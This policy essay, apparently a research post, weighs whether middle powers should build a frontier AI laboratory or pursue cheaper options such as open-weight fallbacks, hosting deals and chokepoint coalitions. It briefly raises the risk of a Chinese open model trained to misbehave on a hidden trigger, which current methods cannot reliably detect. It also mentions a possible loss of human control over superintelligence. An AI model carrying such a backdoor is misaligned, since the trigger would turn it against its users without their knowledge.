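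*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a related bargain, in which a country that is behind gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for leading are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too large nor too small. This is probably because a country far behind has nothing to give up, while a country close behind would rather race. If so, a laboratory some way behind the frontier could be useful in negotiations, even though Leicht thinks half the money buys nothing of strategic value. But in December 2026 the American laboratories are still separate companies, and allies have no joint project to join.

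Supporters of a multinational AI laboratory often call it a "CERN for AI". Belfield thinks the comparison is misleading, because CERN's research has little military use and its members can share it with rivals. An AI laboratory would have to guard its results, and Belfield rules out including China. The American-led F-35 fighter programme is a closer match. Its partners share the costs and get access according to what they pay, and the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. The laboratory that Abecassis and colleagues propose would leave out the United States. They say it would give its members more weight in global AI governance, but their main aim is to protect sovereignty, and they do not propose to absorb the American laboratories.

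### Evaluation, verification and pressure for limits

Other researchers think middle powers would do more for safety if they didn't compete. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that a race between superpowers to superintelligence would end in a major war, a loss of human control, or the dominance of one state. Middle powers would have only a slim chance of competing. Their usual strategy in earlier conflicts was to ally with a superpower and hope it won, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". It succeeds only if the superpower builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a devastating war. If each condition independently had a two-in-three chance of being met, the strategy would succeed less than a third of the time. Even if it did succeed, the ally would have no recourse if the superpower later ignored its sovereignty.

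Leicht's case for building rests on much the same premise, that access to the best AI could decide almost everything. The two differ on whether a coalition could catch up. Members of a coalition that couldn't would be better off if nobody raced. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to support a moratorium on superintelligence even without altruism.

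Any limit would need verification, which middle powers could do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) explains that companies have more capable models in private than they release, so a company that broke an agreement to slow down could build a large lead before its rivals noticed. The longer cheating can go undetected, the more tempting it is. Belfield describes one way to detect it sooner, in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. A similar test can reveal that someone has moved a chip abroad, because its answer takes slightly longer to arrive.

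Through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, Astralis Foundation offered about $10 million in 2026 for work on roles like these, including independent evaluation and neutral checks on agreements. It cites as precedents the EU's binding rules for frontier companies, Britain's AI Security Institute, which other countries copied, and Singapore's work bringing American and Chinese scientists together on a research agenda. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, also wants to use the country's G20 presidency next year to start work on a global code for AI (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

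Leicht argues that most of this is futile because no American government will let other countries decide how American companies develop AI, and Washington will help those companies resist burdensome EU rules. Leicht also warns that campaigns for foreign control have made AI safety less popular in the United States, and recommends that middle powers instead protect themselves from misuse and economic disruption and build the economic strength that might one day give them influence. The September restrictions on Britain's institute support part of this argument, because they showed that evaluators abroad depend on American permission. But the institute has found real problems without owning a laboratory. Verification also doesn't require Washington to take orders from anyone, because it would happen only if the United States and China wanted an agreement and needed someone both could trust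 to check it.

A country with its own frontier laboratory would find it harder to inspect other countries' models. American companies would be much less willing to let the AI Security Institute test their models early if the British government owned a competitor. China would have even more reason to doubt an inspector whose government was building frontier models too. Britain could put the institute under a separate body with its own staff and secrecy rules, but this would help only if its rivals believed the separation was real.

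## What else could the money buy?

A government that decides against a frontier laboratory can still pay to make its supply of AI more secure. Each alternative would cost one country less than a fiftieth of Leicht's $500 billion. But the alternatives guard against different dangers, and several would help least in the situation that leads people to propose a laboratory.

### A spare model, copied or home-made

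The cheapest precaution is to keep a copy of a good open-weight model on machines in the country. The government would download the weights, check them for security problems and pay staff to keep the model ready, so that public services could switch to it if they lost access to American models. One copy of Kimi K3 needs about 64 accelerators, which would cost roughly $6 million at Leicht's prices for chips and buildings, and a hundred copies would cost about $600 million. Coleman and Lawrence want critical British systems to be able to move between suppliers and, if necessary, to models that run in Britain. Those systems have to be adapted in advance, because a hospital can't rewrite its software on the day it loses access.

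A fast-follower would cost more, perhaps a billion dollars a year, because it trains new models. Leicht objects to this spending whether or not Washington restricts access to the best models. If it does, and those models decide wars and markets, a model several months behind is too weak to help. If it doesn't, the country would do better to buy American models and spend the money on using them.

The dilemma is convincing for contests such as hacking, but a cut-off would also take AI away from tax offices and hospitals, whose work is not a contest. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues for an "always-on fallback" for times when access is severely limited. Leicht concedes that a follower gives secure access where the frontier doesn't matter, and lets companies train a model on data too sensitive to share with an American supplier. The dilemma also leaves out timing. Access can close within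 a day, as it did in June, but a developer takes years to build. A country therefore has to pay for its fallback while access is still open.

However, a downloaded copy would do most of this for much less money. Training a model domestically is worth the extra cost only if companies stop publishing good open-weight models or the country can't trust the ones they publish. *Against Comparative Advantage* gives reasons to expect that companies will stop. Meta kept the weights of its Muse Spark model private, partly because the model had crossed the company's safety thresholds, and Alibaba withheld the weights of two Qwen models. Companies that give a model away also find it hard to earn back the billions they spent on it. American companies have another reason to hold back, since a free model as good as their paid ones would undercut their sales.

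The second worry is that someone could train a Chinese model to misbehave in response to a particular trigger. Researchers can't yet reliably find such behaviour, and running the model on domestic machines doesn't remove it. A cautious government could instead use Amazon's Ergo, which is weaker, for as long as Amazon keeps publishing Ergo's successors.

If new open models stopped coming out, the country would still have its old copy, but that copy would fall further behind each month. A fast-follower is therefore insurance against a long American cut-off at the same time as the end of good open models. The two may well coincide, because a government alarmed by what AI can do would have reason to restrict both.

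But a fast-follower would also struggle in those conditions. In the interview with Tom Reed for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Leicht distinguished two kinds. One does all its own research more slowly, so it spends almost as much as a leader and never has the best model to sell. The other learns from the leaders by watching, copying and distilling their models, which it can't do once they close off access. The accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax show that following can be far cheaper than leading, but those companies could still use American models. Nobody has shown that a developer can follow cheaply without access to the leaders' models.

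Publishing the follower's weights might also annoy Washington. Leicht told Reed that if the follower stayed four months behind, every dangerous capability would reach terrorists and hostile states within four months, and American companies would have only that long to sell each model before a free one undercut it. But Moonshot already has much the same effect, so a European developer would make the problem worse only if it overtook the Chinese developers.

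In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht recommends modest support that is open to all developers and doesn't discourage imports, and suggests that European allies could share a company like Mistral as a joint fallback.

### A laboratory that adapts open models

Tony Blair called for a new national AI laboratory in 2023, but the plan in the Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn’t Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) is much smaller. The institute now thinks Britain can't compete at the frontier and doesn't need to. It proposes a UK Open-Source AI Lab that would adapt other developers' published models for health, science and public services.

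Much of the work would be unglamorous engineering. The laboratory would build software that several departments could share, such as safety filters, tests, and deployment tools. Its engineers would also prepare public data for training, maintain the free software on which other systems depend, and distil large open models into small ones that do a single job cheaply. The institute's example is an astronomer sorting a huge set of observations, who needs an efficient model trained on that data rather than a superintelligent one.

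The institute wants a small technical core, plus fellowships for outside contributors, and would start from the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a team of engineers already inside the British government. It doesn't give a budget, but if the laboratory had 150 staff and paid them all £145,000, the top rate the AI Security Institute advertised in 2025, salaries would come to about £22 million a year, less than Leicht's laboratory would spend on staff in a day.

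This option protects against dependence on one supplier, because departments that share standard software can replace one model with another, but it doesn't help in a contest where the best model wins. The institute argues that open models would stay useful even if closed ones pulled far ahead, since people in fields such as medical diagnosis need specialised tools. That is probably right for a tool that reads scans. But the laboratory would depend on foreign companies for the models it adapts, and would have no new ones to adapt if those companies stopped publishing them. It would also report to a minister or to an official in the prime minister's office, so it would be less protected than ARIA from changes in political priorities.

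### Import contracts and hosted data centres

Most foreign customers buy American AI on the supplier's standard terms, which the supplier can change. Leicht proposes that governments instead negotiate a national agreement with each major developer. The agreement would cover the government's own use and set guarantees that private companies could rely on in their contracts. Above all, it would commit the developer to selling in the partner country any model it sells in the United States.

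Most of the cost would be money that the country would spend on AI anyway. At an illustrative $50 a month per person, access for a million public employees would cost $600 million a year. The agreement can't overrule an American order, and a company that obeyed one would probably not owe damages, because commercial contracts usually excuse a supplier when the law prevents it from delivering.

A government can strengthen its position by hosting the supplier's data centres. American developers are short of sites, power and communities willing to accept data centres. In a "compute for access" deal, the country offers quick permits and a power connection, the developer or its partners pay for the buildings and chips, and the developer guarantees parity in return. Few developers would wait four years for a site, but Leicht thinks a country that could have a gigawatt running within one to two years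 would be in a good position to ask for such a deal.

Hosting puts billions of the developer's dollars at stake abroad, which gives it a reason to lobby for an exception if Washington considers a restriction. If the developer breaks the agreement anyway, the host can shut down the data centre. Leicht adds, in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, that countries with 10% of the world's capacity for running models could raise prices everywhere by switching it off together. A few large hosts could plausibly reach that share, since Britain's target of 6 gigawatts, which includes data centres of every kind, is about what forecasters expected OpenAI or Anthropic to have at the end of 2026.

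The record of such deals is poor so far. OpenAI partly withdrew from its planned data centre in Norway, and Microsoft took over the project. Britain relied on the Tech Prosperity Deal with the US government, which was advertised as bringing £150 billion of future investment. In December 2025, American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks. OpenAI later pulled back from its part of the plans, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) says the deal was reportedly on hold by July. Leicht concludes that a country should deal with the companies directly, because Washington can link an agreement on AI to any other dispute. But companies also change their plans, as OpenAI did in both Norway and Britain, and Leicht knew of no deal that yet included guaranteed access.

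Parity agreements also fail in the cases governments fear most. Leicht told Reed that the June shutdown would not have breached one, since Americans lost Fable as well. For models like Mythos, hosting is not enough. The partner's agencies and companies would also have to meet American security standards, including rules about links with China. Reed mentioned a Wired report that officials imposed the June order partly because Anthropic gave Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company they accused of such links.

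Hosting has other drawbacks. Coleman and Lawrence cite an estimate by Carnegie researchers that a 100-megawatt data centre is worth 19% less in Britain than in the United States, mostly because its grid connection takes ten months longer. If a site is worth roughly what it costs to build, a subsidy to close that gap would be $7–9 billion per gigawatt, so speeding up the connection would be a much better use of the money. Data centres are also targets. Gupta notes that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates this year.

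Caffarra, the sharpest critic of these deals, thinks Europe would be paying to deepen its own dependence. The American companies would get land, cheap energy and industrial data, and once a factory had rebuilt itself around their models, the companies would control the terms. In November, *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026) objected above all to the idea that Europe should pay almost any price for access. This is a strong objection to a deal that gives subsidies and factory data in return for a promise. It is weaker if the company pays for its own buildings and customers keep their data and can change supplier, but a government desperate for access might not get those terms. Caffarra's alternative, a European supply of computing and AI, would take years and have to start with American chips.

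### Bargaining with pooled chokepoints

Several middle powers together hold much of what the American AI industry needs. guywj proposes that they form a coalition to bargain for access to American models, and move on to Leicht's laboratory only if that fails. guywj takes the list of what they hold from Judith Dada, who wrote about the idea in the Economist after the June shutdown: Dutch lithography machines, South Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data, and British talent and security expertise. The members would negotiate together, so that Washington could not threaten one of them without risking supplies from the others.

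This option needs almost no public money at the start, because the factories already exist. It needs the same political commitment as the laboratory, though, since Washington could break up either coalition by buying off its members one at a time. guywj treats this as an advantage, because a coalition that collapsed over access would have spared its members from losing $500 billion to the same kind of collapse. In this view, a coalition that held together could later build the laboratory with more credibility.

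The test would be worth running, but it might not measure what guywj wants to know. Dada's list depends on South Korea, Japan and Britain, which Leicht thinks are the least reliable partners. Without them the coalition would be left with ASML, some energy and German industrial data. Washington would also find the demand harder to accept than Leicht's coercion shield, which requires only that Nvidia be free to sell chips, as Nvidia already wants to do. A coalition bargaining for models would be asking American security officials to release something they consider dangerous.

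Threatening to use a chokepoint also makes it less valuable. American companies would start stockpiling and paying for substitutes after the first serious threat, so the laboratory might have less protection when it needed it. Brookings, which opposes such threats, would rather make the mutual dependence more visible and better organised, so that both sides have a reason for restraint. Forethought suggests that allies help the United States stay ahead of China and ask for guarantees in return. That seems more likely to keep the support of Japan and South Korea, but it leaves the allies with little recourse if Washington accepts their help and doesn't honour the guarantees.

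Winter-Levy and two co-authors are more positive about supply-chain chokepoints than about any other asset, finding them valuable in almost every future they consider and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. That supports investing in a position in the supply chain, but it doesn't show that several countries can use their positions together. ASML's monopoly did not protect the Dutch from American pressure, and Hindustan Times describes the middle powers as a disparate group with different feelings about the United States.

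Countries have cooperated a little on AI itself. In the autumn, 20 countries and the EU signed a statement led by Norway and Finland that called for measures to control frontier models, but Britain did not sign, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Signing a statement is easy, so it is little evidence of who would risk a trade war.

A bargaining coalition might at least be easier to reconcile with Pax Silica than a rival laboratory would be. According to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*, the State Department has said that members can't be trusted partners while they engage in initiatives that advance "a competing vision for super intelligence". A coalition that mainly wants to buy more American AI could argue that it has no such vision.

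### A wager on methods that need less computing

Some supporters of sovereignty hope to avoid the race for chips by finding a different way to build AI. ECFR suggests joint research on alternatives, including AI for robots, and argues that better algorithms could lower the cost of frontier development even if today's methods keep working. Abecassis and colleagues want countries to share the expensive first stage of training, then focus on areas where they can succeed without matching the Americans' scale. In Germany, SPRIND's *Leapfrogging Our Way to European Sovereignty in AI* (2025) announced the contest that now pays teams to look for new approaches, and the European Future AI Initiative is a larger effort of the same kind.

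Leicht calls bets on a new AI method long shots. Looking for one takes a lot of computing because researchers have to test many ideas that fail, and the method would probably need large computers before it mattered strategically. The leading laboratories have also changed methods several times without losing their lead. If a better method exists, a rich laboratory is the most likely to find it, and can copy it if someone else finds it first.

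The second point is more serious than the first. Suppose a European laboratory has 50,000 chips and an American company has a million, and the Europeans discover a method that makes each chip ten times as productive. Until the Americans copy the method, the Europeans have the equivalent of 500,000 chips, half as many as their rival. Once the Americans copy it, they have the equivalent of ten million, and their lead returns to 20 to 1. To put the Europeans ahead, the method would have to make each chip more than 20 times as productive and stay secret.

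The calculation assumes that more computing always helps. If the new method stopped improving beyond a certain scale, the gap would close even after everyone had copied it. Small organisations can also make better use of an idea than its inventors. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then far smaller, used it to take the lead. This should encourage newcomers, but it should also worry a publicly funded laboratory that promises open science, because publishing its ideas could let competitors overtake it too.

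A few hundred million euros a year is a reasonable price for a small chance of a large gain, and the money trains researchers even when the ideas fail. But this spending would not protect the country against a cut-off next year.

### Which options fit which danger

The table compares the options by whether a country can still buy American models and how large the frontier premium is. The last row shows a frontier laboratory.

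| Option | Access open, small premium | Access open, large premium | Access cut, small premium | Access cut, large premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of an open-weight model | Cheap everyday substitute | Little use | Covers most needs | Covers routine work only |
| Fast-follower | Unnecessary | Slightly better bargaining position | Covers most needs, even if open releases stop | Covers routine work, but may fall further behind |
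| Open-source laboratory | Better public services | Useful in special fields | Makes switching easier | Useful in special fields |
| Import and hosting deals | Better prices | Prompt access to models on general sale | Some pressure on Washington to reverse | Weak if Washington cites security |
| Chokepoint coalition | Not worth a quarrel | Might prevent a lower tier | Rarely worth a quarrel | Might restore access, at high risk |
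| New methods | Long-term gain if one works | Could narrow the gap | Too slow to help at first | Too slow, unless a discovery comes early |
| Frontier laboratory | Waste of money | Poor value | Very expensive fallback | The strongest answer, if it reaches the frontier |

The last column contains the case for building a laboratory. A country without its own frontier model would have to rely on its bargaining position there, and the cheap options would keep ordinary services running while it negotiated.

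*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four approaches that countries can combine: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing resources, and hedging. Most of the options in the table can also be combined. The open-source laboratory could write the software that lets a ministry change supplier, which would also help the ministry negotiate a better import contract. A fallback model needs chips at home, and a host government could require a data centre to reserve some capacity for it as a condition of approval. Chatham House and Coleman and Lawrence both want Britain to have enough computing under its own control for critical services, so that those services would not depend on seizing an American company's machines in an emergency.

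On the figures above, all the options except the frontier laboratory would together cost one country roughly $17 billion over four years, or 3–4% of Leicht's budget. A subsidised gigawatt of hosting makes up about half of that. The total excludes whatever the chokepoint coalition would lose in a trade dispute, which could be more than all the other costs combined.

Money is therefore a smaller constraint than researchers, electricity and bargaining strength. A fast-follower, a programme on new methods and a frontier laboratory would all recruit from the same small group of researchers, and the frontier laboratory could pay several times more than the others. Leicht's 5–6 gigawatts would use nearly all of Britain's data-centre target and leave almost nothing to offer American developers, so a coalition would have to consider this when choosing host countries.

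Bargaining strength is the hardest to divide. The coalition can threaten to withhold chipmaking machines in return for models or in return for chips, but it is unlikely to win both. Hosting deals also conflict with the coalition. A country with guaranteed access through its own agreement with Anthropic or OpenAI would have much less reason to join a threat against the American chip industry. An American company, in turn, would have little reason to build in a country that was funding its competitor.
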